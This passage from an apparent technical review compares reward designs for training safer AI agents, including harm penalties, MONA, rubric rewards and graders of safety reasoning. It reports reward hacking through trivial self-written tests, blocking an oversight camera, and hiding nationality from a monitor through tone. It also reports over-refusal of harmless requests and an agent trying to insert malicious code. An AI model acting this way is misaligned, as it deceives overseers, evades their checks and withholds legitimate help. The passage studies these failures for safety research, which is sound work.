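*Counterfactual harm* compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, in this case no treatment. If *U* is the value of an outcome to the patient, then

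harm = sum over possible default outcomes of P(default outcome | what happened) × max(0, *U*(default outcome) − *U*(actual outcome))

The maximum stops cases where the act helped from cancelling out cases where it hurt. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving without treatment, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the treatment had no effect, so the patient would have died anyway and the harm is 0.

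| | Recovery rate | Die, but would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

For both treatments, the last column minus the one before it is 30%, which is the improvement over no treatment. Richens and colleagues proved that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected value between the act and the default. A reward that weighs harm and benefit equally therefore depends only on outcome rates. To make harm count for more, they subtract it again with a weight λ:

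reward = *U* − λ × harm

With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1 could give the same result without counterfactuals, but only where treatment 2 is the more harmful one. If treatment 1 killed some patients in another group and treatment 2 was harmless, with recovery rates still at 80%, the reward would favour treatment 1, and retraining on the new patients wouldn't help. Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any reward computed only from the situation, the act and the outcome will fail under some change of this kind. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is.

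It's debatable whether a trainer should want this preference. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer treatment 1. If treatment 2 improved to cure 85% and kill 15%, its score with λ = 1 would be 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775. The agent would still choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with treatment 2.

Reducing expected harm can also require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials, with harm defined as worse symptoms than with no drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. These figures were calculated from the fitted model, not measured in patients who took the lower dose.

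### Which alternative counts as the default

The choice of default can determine which act looks harmful. In the migration example, skipping the backup is worth 1 if the data survives and −99 if it doesn't, while making one is always worth 0.8.

| Default action | Expected harm of skipping the backup | Expected harm of making one |
|---|---|---|
| Make a backup | 1.996 | 0 |
| Skip the backup | 0 | 0.196 |

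If skipping the backup is the default, skipping it causes no harm by definition, while making one causes a small harm in the 98% of cases where it only wastes time. Making the backup still has the higher expected value, but the agent will skip it if λ is above about 9.2. A trainer who used an agent's existing habits as the default could therefore punish it for becoming more careful.

Richens and colleagues answer that the default should reflect what people are entitled to expect. In an example from an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend, the default is that she gives him nothing, so she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him. That seems right, but it means someone has to decide what the agent owes people before anyone can calculate the reward.

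Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend the yes-or-no definition of harm from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) in *Quantifying Harm* (2023). They use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action, so an act causes harm only if it leaves someone below that level when another act would have left them better off. They also compare all the available acts at once. They calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under the definition that uses a default action. The 16% appears to be the patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 (20% × 80%), while the 20% is everyone who dies from treatment 2, including those the disease would have killed.

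For medical treatments, it is also hard to choose the default outcome against which harm is measured. Suppose medication keeps a patient in their present condition, worth 0.5, while surgery gives a full cure, worth 1, but carries a 2% risk of death, worth 0. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.02, so minimizing harm favours surgery. If the default is the patient's present condition, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.01, so minimizing harm favours medication.

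Richens and colleagues object that this definition can classify harmless acts as harmful and is too hard to compute for many machine-learning models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing it is intractable in general, but expect it to be manageable in practice because many cases involve only a few variables.

### What outcome data can establish

A shared-randomness replay can show how the same simulated patient fares with and without treatment, but a clinical trial gives only the recovery rate for each group. As with the two migration scripts, these rates don't show what would have happened in a particular case. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the full range of harm rates consistent with such data and shows that the data determine a single rate only in special cases.

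If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, either treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The earlier figures of 0% and 10% therefore depend on knowing how each treatment works. The 10% figure also assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived without it and patients who would have died. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) note that the share of patients harmed reaches either end of the range only in extreme situations, and they propose tighter bounds.

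This problem is much smaller when the default is safe. If migrations without a backup lose data 2% of the time and migrations with one never do, a backup would have prevented every loss, so the harm rate is exactly 2%. If migrations with a backup also lose data 0.5% of the time, the harm rate is between 1.5% and 2%. In general, the range is no wider than the default's risk. For a rare harm with a nearly risk-free alternative, a trainer can use the ordinary probability of harm with little error.

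### Subtracting estimated harm before training

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a harm penalty to a training method. Their *harm rate* is the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. Their *harm value* is the average size of that loss across everyone, with zero for those who do no worse. In their opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

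The method has two stages. The first uses past records to estimate the mean and spread of outcomes for each action in each situation, and converts them into a harm rate:

harm rate = Φ((mean under the reference − mean under the chosen action) / σ)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between one person's two outcomes. The method then multiplies the harm rate by a penalty weight, β, and subtracts the result from each recorded outcome. The second stage trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

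The penalty is the same for two patients with the same recorded condition and treatment, even if one recovered and the other didn't. The penalty is therefore ex ante, although the outcome it adjusts still depends partly on luck.

To calculate σ, the trainer has to assume a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions, because it can't be estimated from the data. Suppose a treatment improves outcomes by 1 on average, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 with or without it. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and 0% if it is 1. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values for ρ. They also prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. That limit grows with the error in the harm rate, including any error from a wrong ρ, which more data won't correct.

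They first tested the method on simulated data, with these results in the simpler of two settings:

| Penalty weight β | Outcome (higher is better) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty cut harm by 44% and lowered the outcome by less than 2%. Raising the penalty above 0.3 reduced harm almost no further, and at 0.9 the policy did worse than random choices, which scored 1.548. The second setting showed a similar trade-off, with harm falling from 0.096 to 0.035 and the outcome from 3.780 to 3.380 at β = 0.9. All the simulations set ρ to 1 and gave both actions the same amount of noise. Under those conditions, a person's recorded state fully determines whether an action harms them, so the simulations did not cover the harder case in which similar patients respond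 differently.

The second test used HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The ranges cover ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained without a penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
| Trained with β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12% to 13% |
| Trained with β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |

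The penalty halved the harm rate at β = 3 and reduced the outcome by 6% to 12%. However, the harm rates come from the same kind of estimate that training penalized, so they would probably exclude any harm the estimate does not capture.

The main experiments also penalize the harm rate, which, like a count of wins between replays, does not measure severity. If skipping the backup is the reference action, making one has a harm rate of 98%, so a β above about 1.8 would favour skipping the backup. The harm value, which Li, Wu and Shi develop in a supplement, gives less weight to a short delay than to a lost database.

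### Adding up harm across people

A trained agent affects many people, and Beckers and colleagues argue that judging a policy by adding up the expected harm to each of them can give unacceptable answers. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would object more if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if they were picked at random.

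One proposal adds an extra penalty when the average harm to a group exceeds the population's average by a set amount. Someone has to list the protected groups in advance, and a trainer would have to calculate the penalty over many decisions, because a single act doesn't show how a policy distributes harm.

Adding up benefits and harms across people can also justify sacrificing one person. In another of their examples, a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. If the default is doing nothing, the killing produces four extra survivors and one unit of harm, so the reward of Richens and colleagues favours it unless λ, the weight on harm, is above 4. With 20 patients, λ would have to be above 19 to prevent the killing. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by minimizing harm alone, with each person's current state of health as the default, but this can also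 rule out the surgery that would probably have cured the patient.

In a third example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that risk at 80% of the limit. Minimizing expected harm favours the slower car, but most people prefer the faster one even when they know the figures. Beckers and colleagues can match this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. This weighting may describe how people choose, but in a training reward it would remove the penalty for rare, severe harms, which most need an ex ante penalty. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers have to decide when it is justified.

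### Blaming an agent only for what it caused

Comparing harm with a default fails to penalize an agent when someone else would have caused the same harm. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, gives the example of a camper in a dry forest. A safe campsite is worth 10. An unsafe one is worth 20 because it is easier to reach, but camping there burns down the forest, which subtracts 100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway, so the totals are −90 for the safe site and −80 for the unsafe one. An agent that maximizes reward therefore picks the unsafe site and starts the fire. Penalizing counterfactual harm doesn't change its choice if the default is the safe site, because the forest burns in both cases.

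Richens and colleagues handle such cases by holding the other person's behaviour fixed in the comparison. Herlau instead asks whether the agent's act was an *actual cause* of the fire, meaning roughly that the act would have made the difference if the pyromaniac had done nothing. The agent then pays the 100 multiplied by a blame factor, which is the proportion by which its act shortened the expected time until the event:

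blame = 1 − expected time after the act / longest expected time the agent could have achieved

In a small simulation, the trained agent assigned blame of 0.989 to its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 to the pyromaniac's fire. It learned to camp safely and averaged a return of −90.0, while an ordinary agent learned to burn the forest down and averaged −80.0. The designer had to supply a causal diagram, which would be much harder to draw for an agent working on a company's servers.

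Herlau's penalty applies only after a fire has happened, so it is still an outcome reward, and a reckless camper who gets lucky receives no penalty.

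## Rewarding each step by an overseer's forecast

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed training AI agents on an overseer's advance judgement of each step. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic because training adjusts each step using only that step's own reward. Part of that reward is the approval, in which the overseer, either a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The researchers wanted to stop agents from learning harmful plans that no overseer would detect. Approval given in advance also removes luck from the reward, though that wasn't their aim, just as a ranger who judged a campsite before anyone lit a fire would penalize a camper for taking a risk even if no harm followed.

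### Cutting the link to later rewards

Let *r*ᵢ be the ordinary reward for step *i* and *a*ᵢ the overseer's approval of it. When training adjusts that step, it tries to raise the expected value of one of these sums:

ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … to the end of the task

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

As before, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. Ordinary training can reinforce a step because of what it makes possible later, but under MONA, any concern for the future has to come from the overseer. In practice, the trainer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and trains on every step as if it were a complete task.

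Suppose an agent first writes the check that decides whether a migration succeeded, and then runs the migration. The overseer gives a reward of 0.3 for a thorough check and 0.2 for a superficial one. The migration earns 1 if the check passes, which happens 80% of the time with the thorough check and always with the superficial one. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the superficial check, because its expected return is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, while the thorough check's is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. MONA favours the thorough check because it counts only the overseer's reward for that step, 0.3 against 0.2. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that the superficial check would hide lost data, as long as it rates that check slightly lower.

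Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where getting the high reward takes at least two steps that wouldn't be enough separately. They proved that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although the agent can still gain by influencing the current state and the overseer's approval. The theorem only covers incentives, so a step could still accidentally set up a later exploit.

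### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's main reward was the share of these tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with identical rewards. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

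After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests, often the same one ten times, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Trivial tests can still be valid and correct, and even losing the whole quality score would have lowered the reward only as much as failing one test in ten. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests. It got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of reliable tests.

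This result depends partly on the scoring model. In an interview with Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said that the model probably scored comprehensive tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try rewarding correctness alone, which would have given MONA no incentive to favour either good or trivial tests.

MONA also does nothing to stop the model from writing code that simply recognizes the ten tests, because that takes only one step. A length penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this, since 50 extra characters lowered the reward as much as failing a test.

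### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

In the second experiment, the model summarized a synthetic loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitoring model penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

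Ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions and almost no penalties, but the summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change didn't affect its score. Its measured reward was therefore about 0.6 lower, and all of that difference depended on information the model was supposed to ignore.

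The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but ordinary training still produced summaries that conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model was already unlikely to mention it before this training.

### A camera the agent can block

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4 × 4 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but if it blocks the camera it can push in two and earn twice as much, before a small penalty for each step. To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how valuable each position was to an agent that behaved as intended.

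*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final results from the published data and replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
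| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. The second classifier also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant to prevent exploits that nobody has recognized.

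Farquhar and colleagues also trained agents with horizons of several steps. Longer horizons made the exploit more common, but helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy. The horizon could safely be longer if blocking the camera took more boxes, but in practice a trainer wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop, so the method doesn't work only by keeping an agent from discovering the exploit.

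These tasks are deliberately simple. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm. In the July 2026 test runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real project, so that advice may need revisiting.

### When approval depends on simulated outcomes

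A trainer might base approval on a simulation instead of a person's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

They rank possible sources of approval roughly as follows, starting with the safest:

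| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how much the step would help them finish the task | Excludes good plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Excludes good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
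| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Restores most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

This ranking conflicts with the need for accurate risk estimates. Someone thinking through a migration will struggle to tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk. A thousand simulated migrations would show about 20 losses at 2% and about one at 0.1%, yet simulation is near the bottom of the table.

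The conflict is less serious when the simulation measures harm reliably. If a program outside the agent's control compares every record before and after the migration, the agent has little to exploit. But if the simulation relies on the agent's own check to detect data loss, it rewards a superficial check just as ordinary training does.

### The overseer's foresight as a limit

Approval given in advance is an ex ante reward, but the other part of MONA's reward, *r*ᵢ, can still depend on luck if it includes immediate losses. To remove that luck, the trainer would have to leave those losses out of *r*ᵢ and rely on the overseer to account for them in advance.

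Under MONA, losses that appear at a later step don't affect the reward for the earlier one. This removes their noise, but also the information they carry. If the overseer underestimates the risk enough to prefer skipping the backup, MONA keeps rewarding that choice no matter how many databases the agent later loses. With ordinary training, the agent would eventually learn from those losses if they were observed.

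Correcting the overseer with losses from the agent being trained would be risky, because the agent's outcomes would then affect its reward again, through the overseer. Using records of other systems' accidents avoids this problem.

The overseer's foresight also limits how good the agent can become, although the agent can still outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the trained agent earns at least as much measured reward as an expert if the approval for each step equals the true future value of taking that step and then having the expert finish the task. People can also recognize good plans that they wouldn't have thought of.

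Plans whose value the overseer can't see are harder to learn. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for the Go program AlphaGo to learn Move 37, which it played in 2016 and which baffled top players before proving brilliant. Filan is less sure, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's evaluations to see how far it can surpass the amateur.

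This limit applies to precautions as well as dangers. If an agent finds that an unusual order of commands avoids a rare fault, an overseer who sees no point in that order won't reward it.

Small risks can also add up without any multi-step plan. Suppose a migration involves 20 commands, and a shortcut on each saves a little time but adds a 0.1% risk of losing the data. Together, the shortcuts create a risk of about 2%. An overseer who treats anything below 0.5% as safe would approve every shortcut, and each would earn a small reward for saving time. MONA doesn't prevent this, because no shortcut depends on a later reward.

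### Making a step look safer than it is

An agent can also get more approval for a dangerous step by describing it reassuringly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer judges it, but warn that this may make single-step hacking more likely.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model, trained without MONA, that learned from surface features of legal writing. Its answers became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to a conclusion. Training also inflated a score designed to detect this problem. An overseer who rewards the appearance of caution might similarly get an agent that writes long warnings and then skips the backup.

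When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah presented the method in a blog post, also called *MONA*, a commenter similarly objected that training might produce actions that look good to the judges but don't accomplish anything. One suggestion in reply was to show the overseer the immediate result of each step. In a migration, the overseer could then confirm that a backup exists instead of relying on the agent's claim.

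Partial foresight can be worse than none because, as Filan pointed out, an overseer may foresee a good result without noticing the bad way in which the agent would achieve it. For example, an overseer might approve a step because they predict it will pass a superficial check, without realizing that the check can't detect lost data. Lindner thought such an oversight was unlikely when a person imagines the steps, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. Asking the overseer to forecast data loss instead of the check's result would make this mistake less likely.

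Lindner recommends making each step as large as possible while keeping it too small for the model to cause catastrophic harm. This is hard when a single command can delete a database. Dividing the task more finely won't help, so the overseer has to judge that command correctly before it runs.

### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

RLHS, which shows evaluators simulated consequences, addresses the opposite weakness. The chatbot distorted the shoppers' first ratings, so those ratings would have been a poor basis for approval. Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading advice is a single-step problem, and that feedback based on consequences can bring back multi-step hacking. For future superhuman models, they consider it safer to keep feedback based on foresight and improve the overseer's judgement by other means.

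The choice between rewarding forecasts and rewarding measured outcomes depends on whether the agent can more easily influence the overseer's beliefs or the measurement. In the shop, the chatbot supplied most of what customers knew but could not change a television's resolution, so distorted forecasts were the greater danger. They are also the greater danger in a short migration on a copied database if a trusted program compares the records afterwards.

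On a long task where the agent writes the checks or edits the logs, the greater danger is faulty measurement, because an earlier step can make a harmful outcome look harmless. A simulation that relies on those checks will show success, so an overseer who merely finds the earlier step odd may give better protection.

If the agent controls both the explanation and the checks, neither method is reliable. The checks are probably easier to remove from its control, because a separate program can compare the records without reading anything the agent wrote.

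## Grading how an agent handles risk against a rubric

A program can detect lost data by comparing a database's records before and after a migration, but this comparison can't detect a risk that happened to end well. The program can detect such a risk by reading the log of the agent's commands, which shows whether the agent made a backup first. Checking the log is a form of *process supervision*, which means grading how a model worked, while *outcome supervision* means grading only the result.

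Much of the early work comparing process and outcome supervision was in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two led to similar numbers of right answers on school problems, but that with outcome supervision more faulty steps lay behind those answers. Lightman and colleagues (2023) got better results from process supervision on harder problems.

MONA's overseer also judges the process, by forecasting how useful each step will be, whereas a rubric reward usually comes after the run ends. The rubric's checklist can cover the agent's actions, such as making a backup, or its written reasoning, such as noting that a failed migration could destroy the data, and an agent can do either without the other.

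### Checking what the agent did

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with rubrics that mainly cover actions. GPT-5.1 wrote 2,353 tasks for agents with simulated tools, and a rubric for each. In 2,000 of the tasks, doing what the user asks would cause harm or break a safety policy, and the agent should usually refuse. In another 235, called "sensitive", the request is legitimate but a mistake could do damage. The remaining 118 are harmless and discourage the agent from refusing everything.

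Each rubric can cover four dimensions, whose weights depend on the type of task:

| Dimension | Example of a check | Harmful | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | The agent calls one tool before another | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | The amount the agent enters is below a limit | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | The answer contains no dangerous instructions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
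| Helpfulness | The required tool reports success | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Every check is pass or fail. A separate language model judges whether the agent refused, and ordinary programs carry out all the other checks. The agent's score in each dimension is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the weighted share of checks it passes in that dimension, so scores run from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is the weighted average of these scores.

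Two penalties apply outside the rubric. A run that doesn't finish within the length limit gets −0.5, and a finished run loses 0.6 if the reasoning before its final response is empty. Loye and colleagues added the second penalty because a model might otherwise stop reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety checks.

### A rubric for the database migration

The migration would count as a sensitive task. Suppose its rubric has two checks for tool-use safety: the agent makes a backup before migrating (weight 3), and it never calls the delete tool (weight 1). The other dimensions have one check each. The agent has to send the data to the right server, reveal no passwords in its final message and get a success report from the migration tool.

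A careful agent passes everything and earns 1. An agent that skips the backup passes only a quarter of the tool-use checks by weight, so it scores 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5 in that dimension. Its reward is

(2.5 × (−0.5) + 2.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 1) / 8.5 ≈ 0.56

An agent that refuses the task fails the backup check and the helpfulness check, and gets about −0.03.

Skipping the backup therefore lowers the reward by 0.44 even when the data survives, and nobody has to estimate a probability. The reward can still depend slightly on luck through the helpfulness check. If the migration tool reports a failure whenever data is lost, the reckless agent's reward drops from 0.56 to −0.03 in the unlucky 2% of cases.

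However, the rubric reward doesn't measure expected harm. Skipping the backup lowers the reward by 0.44 whether the chance of a loss is 2% or 0.002%, and whether the database holds test data or hospital records. If finishing quickly earned a bonus of more than 0.44, the agent would get a higher reward for skipping the backup. Whoever writes the rubric has to set the weights according to the probability and severity of the harm.

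A RUBAS rubric can give an important check more weight, or make it non-negotiable, so that failing it gives the whole dimension a penalty score. Loye and colleagues also let a language model set the dimension weights for each task, but fixed weights did slightly better, by 0.1 to 3.0 points on safety. Their tests mostly counted failures regardless of severity, so they would have shown little benefit from weights that reflected severity.

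### Safer agents, by varying amounts

Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with a simple rule-based reward. The rule rewards the agent for refusing harmful tasks without calling any tool, for calling only tools on a safe list in sensitive tasks, and for calling any tool in harmless tasks. An agent that skipped the backup would earn the full reward as long as the migration tool was on the safe list.

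They trained three open models with GRPO, sampling eight attempts at each task. The "average risk" in the table is the mean of four benchmark scores, most of which measure how often the agent behaved unsafely, for example by obeying malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Tool-use ability is the score on a general test of calling functions correctly.

| Model | Average risk before | With the rule | With RUBAS | Ability before | Ability with RUBAS |
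|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training failed | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, the rubric clearly beat the rule but reduced tool-use ability by about 4 points, compared with 3 for the rule. On Qwen3-14B, the rubric beat the rule by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, since each figure appears to come from a single training run. With the rubric, GLM-4.7-Flash improved less than the Qwen models, and it didn't improve at all on one of the four tests, in which the user's prompt contains an attack. But the rule-based reward broke that model's ability to use tools in all three runs, so the rubric was at least more stable.

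Most of this concerns requests the agent should refuse, where chance plays little part. Only a tenth of the training tasks are like the migration, where the agent should do the job, but carefully. The tests also used simulated tools, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would reduce gambles that usually succeed.

### Grading the reasoning about risk

A trainer can tell from a log whether the agent made a backup, but not whether it considered that the backup might be corrupt. To check that, the trainer might read the agent's written reasoning. Two projects from 2026 had a language model grade reasoning about safety. They trained models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful help out of a chatbot, and did not involve an agent choosing between risky acts.

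*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) first taught models to begin their reasoning with a paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, the original model, given grading instructions, rates how complex the prompt is and whether the paragraph has a suitable amount of detail. The paragraph earns 1 if it suits the prompt, 0 if it is too superficial or too long, and −1 if it has no safety content. The final answer adds 1 to the reward if it refuses a harmful request or addresses a harmless one, and subtracts 1 otherwise.

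RAPO's name refers to risk, but its levels describe how indirect or complicated a prompt is. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is at the lowest level, and a harmless coding task with many steps can be at the highest. To adapt the method to harm, a trainer would have to replace these levels with ones based on the probability and severity of harm.

Wei and colleagues chose complexity because of a pattern they found in Qwen3-1.7B. On the most complex jailbreaks, safety took up 24.8% of the model's reasoning when it refused and 6.4% when it complied. This doesn't show that the additional safety reasoning caused the refusals, since a model that is about to refuse is more likely to write about safety.

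On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, RAPO cut the share of successful attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 62.3% to 7.4%. GRPO with only the answer reward cut it to 38.5%. But RAPO also lowered the model's compliance with harmless requests that sounded dangerous, from 99.2% to 90.4%.

The reasoning reward seems to have helped mainly when the model was also rewarded for its answer, which gave it a direct incentive to act on its reasoning. On the most natural reading of an ablation with Qwen3-1.7B, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time after the introductory training. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 34.4% when it rewarded only the reasoning, 22.3% when it rewarded only the answer, and 15.8% when it rewarded both.

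*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the grading more specific. Before training, a language model writes guidelines for each harmful prompt, stating what good safety reasoning should include and what harmful content the response might contain. GPT-4o then scores each response from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the reasoning properly assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice alongside the refusal. The reward is the sum of the four scores.

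The guidelines reduced the grader's average error, measured against human scores, from 0.158 to 0.101. In a separate check, people agreed with its grades for reasoning 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested the trained models on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores the reasoning separately from the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models using GRPO with a single reward for a safe response.

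| Model and training | Safe answers | Sound safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 71.75% | 24.62% |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 98.75% | 27.25% |
| SAVeR² | 98.88% | 77.92% |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 85.12% | 38.38% |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 99.88% | 40.88% |
| SAVeR² | 99.75% | 76.25% |

The single reward taught the models to give safe answers almost every time while their reasoning hardly improved, so a trainer who checked only the answers would have seen no reason to grade the reasoning. It is less clear whether the extra reasoning also makes the answers more robust. Dropping the reasoning reward from SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's resistance to WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 89.6%, yet the version with a single reward resisted 99.2% of the same attacks. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, SAVeR²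 scored at least 99%, compared with 92% to 95% for the single-reward version.

The gain was also much smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. SAVeR² raised that model's score for sound reasoning to 30.63%, only 4 points above its score with the single reward, so the method may depend on the model already being able to reason fairly well about danger.

### Refusals that only look safe

A model can easily score well with a safety grader by refusing requests. When trained without harmless prompts, the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model refused 48% of the harmless requests in Sun and colleagues' tests, up from about 5% before training. Adding harmless prompts, with rewards for recognizing them and answering helpfully, reduced this to 22% but lowered safety by about 3 points.

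In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward favours refusal. They trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. A much larger model then compared their outputs from before and after reinforcement learning and judged which were reward hacking. The table shows the share of outputs judged to be reward hacking for a model with 2 billion parameters.

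| What the reward checked | Clear-cut questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only, favouring refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

With the first reward, reward hacking was even more common among outputs that had gained reward during training, so training was reinforcing bad answers. Larger models hacked less, but the same reward still made a 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse in 54.9% of comparisons.

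The last row shows that adding a check may not fix a rubric. The extra check was meant to make the model look at the image, but the model could pass it by naming likely objects. A check that searched an agent's reasoning for the word "backup" would have the same weakness.

Checks on actions can also favour inaction. If the backup check in the migration rubric were worded as a ban on migrating before making a backup, an agent that did nothing would pass every safety check. It would earn 0.41 with the helpfulness weight and a perfect 1 without it.

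### Claiming credit for work not done

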